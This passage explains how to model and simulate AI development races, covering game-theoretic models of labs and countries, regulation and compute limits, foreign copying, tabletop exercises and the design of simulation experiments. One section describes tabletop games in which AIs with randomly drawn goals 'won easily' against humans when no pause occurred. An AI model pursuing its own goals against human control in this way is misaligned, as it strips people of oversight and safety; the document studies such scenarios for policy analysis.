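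| Minimum for the adapting company | Safety added by the builder | Safety of the final product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety in this example. A lower minimum changes nothing because the builder earns more by continuing to contribute. Above 0.50, the companies must make the product safer than they otherwise would have. An analyst who compared only no rule and a minimum of 1.00 would conclude that stricter regulation improves safety and miss the range where it reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety in every game of this form in which both companies receive part of the revenue.

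Regulating both companies avoids the problem. If the builder must reach a safety level of 0.50 and the final product must reach 1.00, each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. Without regulation, each company wants the other to contribute more to safety, but neither can trust a promise to do so.

This model's outcome is safety, so it doesn't project a date. But a builder that cuts safety work might move the freed compute into capability research. In Gan's equation, moving the 5% that labs devote to safety into research would make the milestone arrive about half a month earlier.

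### What a 69-month race requires

The largest delay in this literature comes from a rule that binds every lab. In Gan's game, three racing labs reach the milestone after 18 months. Under a rule that sets the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

The 18 months, the 75% and the racing labs' 50% research share are all inputs, and Gan fitted the importance of arriving early to the 50% share. The model therefore can't show that competition produces an 18-month race. It does calculate the 69 months, which depends on Gan's assumptions about danger, safety research and compute, but not on the fitted importance of arriving early.

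Under the arrival formula, the rule would have to cut the research share from 50% to 0.06% to delay arrival from 18 months to 69. Research capacity doubles every twelve months, so it grows 53.8-fold in 69 months. Subtracting 1 gives 52.8, which is 28.9 times the corresponding figure for 18 months, 1.83. Because progress depends on the square root of research compute, the research share must fall by a factor of 28.9 squared, or about 835, which gives the 0.06% that Gan reports.

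For almost five years, a lab under this rule would have less research compute than a racing lab has at the start. It reaches the milestone after 69 months only because its total compute grows nearly 2,900-fold. If compute didn't grow and the racing labs still took 18 months, the same cut would lengthen the race to 43 years.

The best common research share also depends on the assumed danger. When Gan lowered the probability of catastrophe in the full-speed race from 75% to 25%, it rose to 0.72%, for which the formula gives an arrival after about 48 months. Gan also considers a milder common rule that can delay the milestone by at most a year. It allows 7.7% of compute for research, so the labs reach the milestone after 30 months, with a 47% probability of catastrophe.

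The fitted race doesn't hold for all inputs. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value for the importance of arriving early makes labs choose a 50% research share. If the period is shortened to nine months and the original value is kept, labs choose the 95% maximum and finish in seven months, while the common rule still lengthens the race to 63 months.

One lab acting alone achieves far less. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. By the arrival formula, those rivals reach the milestone after 20.1 months, a delay of two months instead of 51. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. Even this small delay isn't certain. Gan shows that rivals can respond to a modest cut by speeding up if the prize for leading is small compared with a lab's other potential gains.

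Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, but this follows directly from leaving the research share free, much like the zero delay from SB 53. The model can't represent an auditor's warning that leads a board to postpone a training run, which would slow a real lab. If the audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the labs in the model would raise their research share to 61% and arrive about a month sooner.

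### How labs respond to the law

Most of these calculations assume that a rule starts on time and that labs obey it. AI Futures Project argues that the US government could require pacing today with "little setup time". A reader commenting on the post disagrees, saying that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or limits on capability, that rule-making often takes 12 to 24 months, and that companies can sue to block a rule. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but a delay that long would matter a great deal in an 18-month race, especially if labs used it to get ahead.

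| When the 5% limit on research starts | Labs carry on as before | Labs raise research to 95% until it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 33.1 months | 33.1 months |
| After 12 months | 26.5 months | 21.3 months |
| After 18 months | 18.0 months | 14.6 months |

If the government announces the limit a year in advance and labs rush to beat it, the delay shrinks from 15 months to about three. With 18 months' notice, the law brings the milestone forward by more than three months, because the labs reach it before the law takes effect. Few labs could take nearly all their compute away from customers, so the last column shows an extreme case.

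Companies can also change the law before it passes. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill that would have imposed strict liability on developers, before the state adopted SB 53. If simulated labs could lobby, the analyst would set only the initial bill, and the simulation would determine the strength of the final law. That may be more realistic, but it wouldn't measure how much a given law delays AI.

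Even a little cheating has a large effect when the limit is strict. Under the 5% limit, a lab that secretly uses another 5% of its compute for research arrives after 28.2 months instead of 33.1. Under Gan's common rule, hiding just 1% shortens the time from 69 months to 45. Inspectors would therefore need to account for almost every chip. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests restricting the flow of data into and out of each server rack, since large training runs move far more data than serving customers does. It estimates that serving customers requires about 20 kilobytes a second per rack and proposes a limit of 100.

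Moving compute abroad weakens a domestic law in the same way, even if the lab breaks no rules. Suppose a lab moves a tenth of its compute to a country without the 5% limit, uses all of it for research and obeys the limit at home. Research then gets 14.5% of the lab's total compute, and the delay falls from 15 months to less than eight.

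## Changing the strength of foreign competition

A foreign rival can reduce the delay from a domestic law even if every domestic lab obeys the law. In Gan's equation, a US law that limited research to 5% of compute would make an American lab take 33.1 months to reach the milestone instead of 18. If a Chinese lab needed 28 months, it would get there first, and the law would delay the first arrival by ten months instead of about fifteen.

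How much a domestic law can delay AI development depends on foreign competition. But an analyst won't learn much by raising a single competition score from 3 to 7, because the score combines at least four quantities: the rival's compute, how many months behind it is, how quickly it copies or steals the leader's work, and how close the leader thinks it is.

### Why belief alone can move the date

The first three quantities describe the rival. The table uses Gan's equation to estimate when a foreign lab would arrive if an American lab takes 18 months. Both labs spend half their compute on research. A lag of six months means the foreign lab reaches the automated coder six months after the American lab.

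| Foreign lab | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Same compute, no lag | 18.0 months |
| Same compute, six-month lag | 20.4 months |
| A quarter of the compute, no lag | 26.6 months |
| A quarter of the compute, six-month lag | 28.1 months |
| A quarter of the compute, copies each American advance after six months | 24.0 months |

With equal compute, the foreign lab's six-month lag shrinks to 2.4 months by the end, because its compute has doubled by the time it starts. Copying saves the smaller lab about four months. But the American lab arrives first or ties in every row, so the first arrival stays at 18 months. A rival that stays behind can change that date only if the leader reacts to the rival.

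The leader reacts to what it believes about the rival, which may be wrong. Suppose Alder's only competitor is a foreign lab 30 points behind. Under its written rule, Alder puts 50% of its computing power into research and, with the same coin tosses as before, reaches 100 in the tenth quarter. If a mistaken intelligence report places the foreign lab within 15 points, Alder puts in 80% and reaches 100 in the sixth quarter, a year earlier, although the rival hasn't changed. A simulator therefore needs separate variables for the actual gap and the gap the leader perceives.

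### When the follower learns from the leader

Chinese labs can learn from American ones by stealing their models and methods, or by *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Slowing the American labs also slows the Chinese ones if they depend on this, but otherwise only narrows the gap between them.

The difference greatly affects the date. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind an American lab that is 18 months from the milestone, and both advance at the same steady pace. A US law then halves the American lab's pace. The Chinese lab's progress from copying slows in proportion and stops once the lab catches up.

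| Share of Chinese progress from copying | Time to catch up if the American lab halts | Time to catch up if it runs at half pace | First arrival anywhere at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| A quarter | 8 months | 16 months | 29 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

The same law delays the first arrival by 6, 11 or 18 months. In the last row, the Chinese lab catches up after two years. It then has nothing left to copy, so it advances no faster than the American lab.

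AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In the simple model above, those figures imply that between a third and two thirds of China's progress comes from copying. Because the figures are judgments rather than measurements, an analyst should try several values for that share.

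The compute gap offers an indirect check on that share. If a Chinese lab had only a tenth of the leader's compute, for example, Gan's equation would have it arrive about 15 months later even if both started at the same point. If such a lab lagged by only four to eight months, something other than its own chips would have to explain the smaller gap, which could be copying or more efficient methods.

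A Chinese lab can also rent advanced chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to prevent the use of remote access to get around existing limits on shipping chips to China.

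In a simulator, this rule would reduce the rival's compute by an amount that depends on how many licences the government grants, so the analyst would have to try several values. If the Chinese lab with a quarter of the compute and a six-month lag lost half its chips, it would arrive after 32.6 months instead of 28.1. This wouldn't change the date of the first arrival if the American lab still took 18 months. But if a 5% limit slowed the American lab to 33.1 months, the Chinese lab would arrive first, and the chip rule would delay that first arrival by 4.5 months.

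AI Futures Project argues that American labs can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead. A simulator can produce this result only if it lets security improve over time and makes theft harder as security improves.

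### The race as a choice between two strategies

How a government responds to a rival depends on what it thinks the rival will do. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the race to one decision. Two countries each choose a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which moves resources away from managing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. If both choose the same strategy, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower probability, x, of coming first.

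Accelerating against a cautious rival is worth

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

before subtracting the cost of the danger. If this gain exceeds c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the gain is smaller than c, they face a coordination game, in which each wants to do whatever the other does.

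Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 25%. The gain from accelerating is then 20. If the danger costs 10, both countries accelerate. If it costs 30, these are a country's expected payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

A country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, a threshold equal to the gain divided by the cost. A report that lowered this estimate from 70% to 60% would make the country accelerate, even if its rival's plans hadn't changed. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification, which lets each country show the other that it is holding back.

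In another version, the countries invest repeatedly until AGI arrives and receive smaller payoffs along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems distant. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds the danger by 10 points, but holding back earns a country one extra point in each round without AGI. If each country commits to one strategy, mutual restraint is stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below about 9%. An analyst who updates a progress model to give earlier AGI dates might therefore need to make the simulated governments less cooperative too.

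The game can't show that racing brings AGI sooner. In the repeated version, AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round whatever the countries do, so accelerating changes only who gets it and how dangerous it is. To estimate the effect on timelines, an analyst would have to connect the choice to accelerate to a model of AI progress. If accelerating meant raising the research share from 50% to 95% in Gan's equation, and both countries did so, the milestone would arrive in 14.6 months instead of 18.

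The model also assumes the countries are identical and equally well informed. Abraham and colleagues list both assumptions among its limitations, along with the possibility that the second country benefits from the first one's work. One such benefit is copying, which raises B and so makes coming first less valuable and restraint more attractive.

### Why a greater danger may not stop the race

In that game, a large enough danger makes mutual restraint possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a player's choice between deploying AGI and letting its rival deploy it first, and reaches the opposite conclusion.

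Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The winner takes the whole value of a safe AI. The risk of catastrophe is 50% whichever player deploys, so it doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and letting the rival do so. Deploying first is better than coming second if a safe AI is worth more than 20, because a 50% chance of gaining 20 covers the deployment cost. But deploying produces an expected profit only if a safe AI is worth more than 120. Between those values, in what the paper calls the "suicide region", each player deploys despite expecting a loss.

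If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 200 instead of 100, the upper boundary rises to 220, while the lower one stays at 20. The greater danger widens the range in which deployment is not worth the risk, but it doesn't delay deployment.

Distrust makes matters worse by leading players to deploy sooner. If a player believes that its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%, the value at which it deploys falls from 20 to 10. If a catastrophe means a loss of 200, that value falls to zero. So the players who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals deploy first, whether or not the rival's AI is less safe.

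The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, the added danger disappears if both countries hold back. The pre-emption paper attributes the difference to timing, because the countries in that game choose before the race begins, while its own players are already racing. Anyone building a simulator therefore has to decide whether the actors can agree to wait. If they can't, the simulation will show that danger doesn't deter them, however large the analyst makes it.

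According to the paper, monitoring could help while neither player is close to deployment, but it might set off a final sprint once one of them gets close. Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to rush. In the paper's example, giving the loser a quarter of the AI's value would raise the deployment threshold from 20 to 40, and an equal split would remove the incentive to go first. The paper calculates how valuable AI must be before players deploy it, but leaves the optimal deployment date for later research.

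### How long a lead lasts

Both models take the value of coming first as given. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, studies when an early lead in AGI becomes lasting economic dominance. Its model tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a follower in technology, AI use and hardware. Each gap can widen the others. For example, wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, and higher income pays for more hardware.

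Nobody knows how strong these effects would be, so Sytsma drew most of their values at random from wide ranges. The initial advantages are yearly growth rates that last for the length of the head start and then fade.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Rate at which a technology lead grows by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 a year |
| Rate at which a lead in using AI grows by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 a year |
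| Rate at which a hardware lead grows by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 a year |
| Effect of using AI on technology | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of better technology on the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of higher income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Strength of hardware bottlenecks | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Extra output from using AI | 1 to 16 times |
| Depreciation of capital | 7% to 12% a year |
| Initial advantage in each of the three areas | 0 to 1 |
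| Length of the head start | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months |

In about 21% of the 4,000 runs, the economies moved back towards equality. In 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in the remaining 28% the economies diverged without reaching that gap. A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more common. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs with such a gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a 24-month head start.

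The 51% depends heavily on the first range in the table, where a positive value means that a technology lead reinforces itself, so it isn't a probability that dominance will happen. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 runs should have had a self-reinforcing lead, and 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap came from this group. A 100-fold gap therefore appeared in roughly 78% of runs with a self-reinforcing lead and 5% of the others. An analyst who gave such a lead only a one-in-five chance would get a 100-fold gap in about 20% of runs instead of 51%, with the same equations.

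Sytsma also tested policies for the follower, including one in which it restricts the leader's compute and supply chains and slows the leader's research once the leader's income is five times the follower's. At medium strength, this prevented the 100-fold gap in 6% of the cases with a self-reinforcing lead and 68% of the others, though the second group contains only about 80 runs. The strongest version raised these figures to 12% and 93%. Acting earlier helped most against a self-reinforcing lead, where the strongest version prevented about 25% of the extreme gaps if the follower acted early. These results don't measure the effect of American chip controls, because those are a leader's attempt to hold back a follower.

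The model's economies already have AI that can replace human workers, so it measures how long a leader takes to become dominant, not how long AGI takes to develop. Among runs with a self-reinforcing lead, those that reached the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average. An analyst simulating AI timelines shouldn't report those ten years as a timeline to AGI, but could use the model to estimate how much a country would lose by coming second, and so how hard its government might race.

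### What players did in 43 games

The formal models specify in advance what each country wants and can do, while tabletop games let the players decide much of this. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects, secretly if it wishes. The facilitator sometimes rolls dice to settle the result.

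Some patterns kept returning:

- Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it could change who was ahead near the end of a game.
- Companies usually sided with their own governments, which turned the race into a contest between two national blocs.
- In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop that AI jointly, and defections from those agreements were common.
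- Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

In almost all games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it. This fits the logic of pre-emption, but the players also knew the game was about to end and had no real lives or companies at stake.

The frequent theft in the games supports giving a simulated rival some way to copy the leader. It isn't evidence of how often theft would succeed in reality, because the game resolves attacks using a "cyber power" score given to each team. Other patterns also come partly from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the slow government responses are not an independent finding. They also set AI progress to be faster than their own median forecasts, so the dates in the games are inputs.

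Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they regularly shared lessons with each other, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth and came from circles interested in AI risk. These players might therefore worry more about safety than real executives do, which makes their refusal to wait more striking.

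There is also a limit to what can be learned about China from the games. Players portrayed its government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, but they came predominantly from the United States and Europe. The only in-person game outside those regions was in Singapore. An analyst who gave a simulated China this level of caution would be relying on how mostly Western players see the country.

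### The same game with a different country pushing for a pause

A pair of tabletop exercises on a similar subject came closer than Intelligence Rising to an experiment that changes one input at a time. In one, a competent US government that greatly feared losing control of AI led a successful push for an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the same competence and fears, while the US government was much less concerned. No pause followed, and the AIs won easily.

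A player in both attributed the reversal to bargaining power. When the United States proposed a pause, its alternative was to continue a race it would probably win, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China made the proposal, it had little to offer a leader who didn't share its fears. Even Brazil, an economic partner, was afraid to support China against the United States. The symmetrical game by Abraham and colleagues can't produce this reversal, because its two countries have equal leverage.

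One game per condition can show that an outcome is possible and suggest a reason for it, but it can't show that the change caused the outcome. Even if it made no difference which country was playing and each side had an even chance of winning, two games would come out this way one time in four. The organisers also drew the AI's goals at random, and those goals could affect who won as much as diplomacy did. Skill may have mattered too, as another participant thought that China could have pushed harder for an early deal, although China had little time because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

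The two games also differed in more than one way. The government pushing for a pause had a large compute advantage in the first game and a disadvantage in the second, and the United States went from fearful to unconcerned. To test whether bargaining power explains the reversal, an analyst could keep both governments' attitudes from the second game, give the AI the same goals, and give China as much compute as the United States. If the explanation is right, China should get its pause more often.

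## Planning the runs and measuring each input's effect

The organisers of the two pause games played each version only once. An analyst with a program can run every combination of inputs many times. The choice of combinations and the number of runs still matter, because poor choices can hide a large effect or make random variation look like one.

### Eight versions of one race

Suppose an analyst wants to know how regulation, the number of labs and a foreign rival affect the milestone date. Each input has two settings, which gives eight combinations. The numbers below are invented, and each is the average number of months until the first lab anywhere reaches the milestone.

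| Labs | Foreign rival | Weak regulation | Strong regulation | Delay from regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Weak | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| 6 | Weak | 22 | 38 | 16 |
| 3 | Strong | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 6 | Strong | 19 | 22 | 3 |

Strong regulation delays the milestone by 16 months on average when the rival is weak, but by only 3.5 months when the rival is strong. The difference of 12.5 months is the interaction between regulation and rival strength, and it is much larger than the effect of the number of labs. Going from three labs to six brings the milestone forward by 1.75 months on average.

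Many analysts would start from a baseline, such as weak regulation, three labs and a weak rival, and change one input at a time instead of running all eight combinations. Strong regulation would then add 16 months, having six labs would subtract 2 and a strong rival would subtract 4. Each result is correct, but adding all three to the baseline predicts 34 months for strong regulation, six labs and a strong rival, while the simulator gives 22. The prediction is a year too late because the analyst measured the effect of regulation only against a weak rival. An analyst who started with a strong rival and three labs would report that the same law adds four months.

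### What one-at-a-time analysis leaves out

The more inputs a simulator has, the less an analyst learns by changing one at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues explain this with geometry in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. The points tested all lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space.

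One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis is nevertheless common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 34% used it, while 41% varied inputs together. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or didn't make their method clear. Varying one input at a time is adequate if the model is linear, meaning that each input always has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The reviewers could confirm that the model was linear for fewer than one paper in ten.

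Gan also varies most parameters one at a time. The model can't reproduce the assumed 50% research share if the race is shorter than about 13 months or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan found each limit with the other quantity at its baseline value, so the results don't show where the limits would be if both quantities were below baseline.

Changing one input at a time is still a good way to start, especially if the analyst tries many values. In Gan's race, adding a third lab changes the date a lot but adding a fifth doesn't change it at all, and comparing only two labs with five would miss that plateau.

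### What to decide before the first run

A simulator produces many numbers, and an analyst who looks through them afterwards will probably find a striking one. The eight-condition example allows seven separate tests: three for the inputs, three for pairs of inputs and one for all three together. If no input had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, propose choosing the output and the goal first, and only then the inputs, method and values. For an AI race, the procedure could be:

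1. Define the milestone, say whose AI counts, and choose how to treat runs that never finish.
2. Fix the baseline and write down the main comparison, such as the delay from regulation against a strong rival.
3. Choose the range of each input and give a reason for it.
4. Make a small batch of trial runs to see how much the date varies through luck, then calculate how many runs the comparison needs.
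5. Run every combination with the same set of seeds, as far as possible.
6. Carry out the planned comparison first, and label anything found afterwards as exploratory.

The reasons in step 3 should come from outside the simulator. For example, "strong regulation" could mean the 5% limit on research that the AI Futures Project proposed, and a range for the rival's lag could include the group's estimate of four to eight months. If the analyst picks the strongest law that the simulator can handle, the resulting delay may come from a law that no government would consider.

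### How many runs are enough

Suppose the milestone date varies between runs of the same condition with a standard deviation of 8 months. To compare the average dates in two conditions, the analyst needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs in each, where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation and δ (delta) is the shift to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there is no real shift, only one experiment in twenty will report one. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that four experiments in five will detect a shift of size δ if it exists.

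For the 3.5-month delay, the formula gives about 82 runs per condition. Detecting a shift half as large, 1.75 months, takes four times as many runs, about 328, because the formula divides by δ². For the 16-month delay, the formula gives only about four runs, but so few would give a poor estimate of the spread.

These figures are for comparing averages. If some runs never finish and the analyst compares medians instead, they need about 57% more runs, or 129 for the 3.5-month delay, assuming the dates follow a bell curve.

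Running all eight combinations is efficient because each run helps measure the effects of all three inputs. With 82 runs per combination, the total is 656, of which 328 have three labs and 328 have six. That is enough to detect the 1.75-month average effect of the number of labs. A one-at-a-time design would need 328 runs in each of its four conditions, or 1,312 in total, to detect a shift of that size, and it would not measure the interaction.

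More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the simulator's random draws. With a fast program, an analyst can make a million runs and find that a three-day delay is statistically significant. But if the equation for AI progress is wrong, more runs won't correct the error.

### Giving every condition the same luck

Analysts can reduce the number of runs by reusing seeds, because much of the luck then cancels when they subtract one date from the other. The variance of the difference between two matched runs is

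Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the last term, the covariance, measures how far the two dates rise and fall together. If both conditions have the same spread and the correlation between them is ρ (rho), the required number of runs falls by a factor of 1 − ρ.

| Shift to detect | Unrelated luck | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 82 | 41 | 8 |
| 1.75 months | 328 | 164 | 33 |

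The savings can be that large in practice. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) matched the random draws in models of disease and health. For some uses, they needed less than a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

However, two runs with the same seed can still use different random numbers for the same event. Most programs take random numbers in order from a single sequence, so if simulating a law uses one extra number, every later event gets a different number than it would have without the law.

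The race between Alder and Birch shows how this can create a false delay. Suppose the government inspects the labs every quarter, and the program tosses a coin to decide whether the inspector comes in the morning or the afternoon. The time of day can't affect AI progress. But if the program takes that toss from the same sequence as the labs' luck, just before the labs' own toss, the labs get the second, fourth, sixth and eighth tosses in their first four quarters. With the original seed, these are tails, heads, tails and tails. Alder has 68 points after a year instead of 72 and reaches 100 in the seventh quarter instead of the sixth, so the inspections appear to delay the milestone by three months.

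*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same fault using a placebo vaccine. Its example suggests a test in which an analyst adds a law that does nothing and checks whether any date changes. If one does, the seeds aren't giving both runs the same random draws. Unchanged dates don't prove that they are, since a shifted sequence can produce the same date by chance.

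As a remedy, Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "Birch's luck, quarter 4". The event then gets the same number whatever else happens in the run. This matters especially when the number of labs changes, because a new lab would otherwise use up numbers meant for the existing ones.

The analyst still has to decide what counts as the same event. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who has the same clinic appointment in two simulations but sees a different health worker. The random draw that determines infection could be tied to the appointment or to that patient and health worker. Similarly, if a law causes Birch instead of Alder to do the first very large training run, the analyst must choose whether to tie the random draw to the lab or to the training run. The choice affects comparisons between individual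 pairs of simulations, but not the average date in each condition.

When language models play the labs, the analyst can still match the breakthroughs, chip shortages and other events that the program draws across conditions. Matching the players' decisions is harder, because mentioning a law in the prompt may change a model's answer from its first sentence onward, even with the same random draws. If the program's events account for half the variance in dates and the players' decisions vary independently, the correlation between matched runs is 0.5 and the comparison needs 41 runs per condition instead of 82.

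### What the runs cost when language models play

Ghiberdic and Zoe L don't report the cost of their AI race simulation, but its rules determine how many language model calls each turn requires. Each of four labs makes a proposal, and a jury of three models reviews each one, which takes 16 calls. Two more juries of three bring the total to 22. If every lab uses both its allowed revisions, the total rises to 54, not counting messages between labs.

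If the eight-condition experiment used this design with monthly turns and stopped each run at the milestone, the average run would last 26 months, so 656 runs would take between 377,000 and 925,000 calls. At an assumed two cents a call, they would cost about $7,500 to $18,500. The real price would depend on the models and on how much of the game's history each prompt includes. Detecting effects half as large would cost four times as much.

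Most of that money would go to the juries, which account for 18 of the 22 calls in a turn without revisions. If ordinary code checked whether each lab could afford its actions, and a progress model determined capability, only the four labs' decisions would need a language model. The same experiment would then take about 69,000 calls and cost about $1,400.

Analysts can save more by using written rules for the broad search and language models only for the conditions that turn out to matter. They should also mix the order of the runs. If all the runs with weak regulation come first and a provider updates its language model halfway through the experiment, the update could be mistaken for an effect of regulation.

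### Choosing combinations when there are many inputs

A *factorial design*, like the one with eight conditions, includes every combination of the chosen values. If each of k inputs has two values, there are 2^k combinations, so ten inputs give 1,024. Using more values per input increases the total quickly. Borgonovo and colleagues studied a model of how organisations make decisions, with two values for four of the inputs and three values for the other six. This gave 11,664 combinations, each of which they ran with 100 seeds.

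Giving the simulated organisation more occasions to make decisions raised the share of decisions that solved problems in 73.5% of the comparisons and lowered it in the rest. The effect was always positive when a hierarchy determined which problems came up on which occasions, but only 47% of the time without that hierarchy. Changing one input at a time would also have led the researchers to recommend the wrong structure for the organisation.

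For slower simulators, Borgonovo and colleagues suggest a *fractional factorial* design, which includes only some of the combinations. The analyst has to choose these carefully. Suppose someone runs only four of the eight invented conditions:

| Regulation | Labs | Rival | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | Weak | 40 |
| Weak | 6 | Weak | 22 |
| Weak | 3 | Strong | 20 |
| Strong | 6 | Strong | 22 |

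Although each setting appears twice, these four conditions can't separate the effect of the number of labs from the interaction between regulation and the rival. The races with six labs now take 22 months on average and those with three take 30, so doubling the number of labs seems to bring the milestone forward by eight months instead of 1.75. The other 6.25 months come from the interaction. With five inputs, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations can separate each input's effect from every interaction between two inputs.

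Factorial designs suit inputs with a few distinct settings, such as a law that either passes or doesn't. For inputs that can take any value in a range, analysts often use *Latin hypercube sampling*. For n runs, they divide each input's range into n equal bands, draw one value from each band, and combine the values of different inputs at random. Here is an invented sample of five runs:

| Run | Limit on research, 0–50% | Rival's lag, 0–20 months | Doubling time of compute, 5–15 months |
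|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 13 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 2 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 25% | 17 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 33% | 6 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 47% | 10 | 8.1 |

A Latin hypercube design with five runs samples each fifth of every input's range exactly once, whereas a factorial design with five values for each of three inputs would need 125 runs. Random draws, like those in Sytsma's model of economic dominance, can miss parts of a range by chance. Five runs are far too few to measure interactions between inputs, and a common rule of thumb is to start with about ten runs per input. The analyst can then fit an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, and use it to estimate the date for combinations that weren't run. The emulator needs checking against new simulator runs because it can smooth over a sudden change, such as a foreign lab taking the lead.

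*Morris screening* is useful for discovering which of many inputs deserve more attention. The analyst starts at a random combination, changes each input once in random order, and records an *elementary effect* for each:

EE = (date after the change − date before it) / size of the change

Repeating this from r starting points takes r × (k + 1) combinations for k inputs, so ten inputs and ten starting points need 110. For each input, the analyst calculates the average of the elementary effects, ignoring their signs, and the standard deviation of the effects with their signs kept. A large average means the input matters, while a large standard deviation means its effect depends on the other inputs or on its own starting value.

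In the eight-condition example, with each change counted as one step, the four elementary effects of regulation are 16, 16, 4 and 3 months. Their average is 9.75 months and their standard deviation is 7.2. For the number of labs, the average is 1.75 months and the standard deviation is 0.5. Screening would therefore identify regulation as important and its effect as variable, but wouldn't show that the rival causes the variation. Random differences between runs can also distort the results. If dates have a standard deviation of 8 months between runs and the seeds aren't matched, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 11 months, so even an input with no effect would appear to matter.

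### Dividing up the variation

Analysts often vary all the inputs at once and report the resulting spread of dates. In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI drew 10,000 sets of parameter values for Davidson's takeoff model. The spread shows how uncertain the result is, but not which inputs cause the uncertainty. Epoch AI examined the importance of the parameters in a separate analysis, which it described as "superficial".

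*Sobol indices* divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The first-order index of an input X is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the date and E[Y | X] is the average date for a given value of X. It measures how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if the analyst knew X. The total index also counts every interaction that involves X:

S_T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

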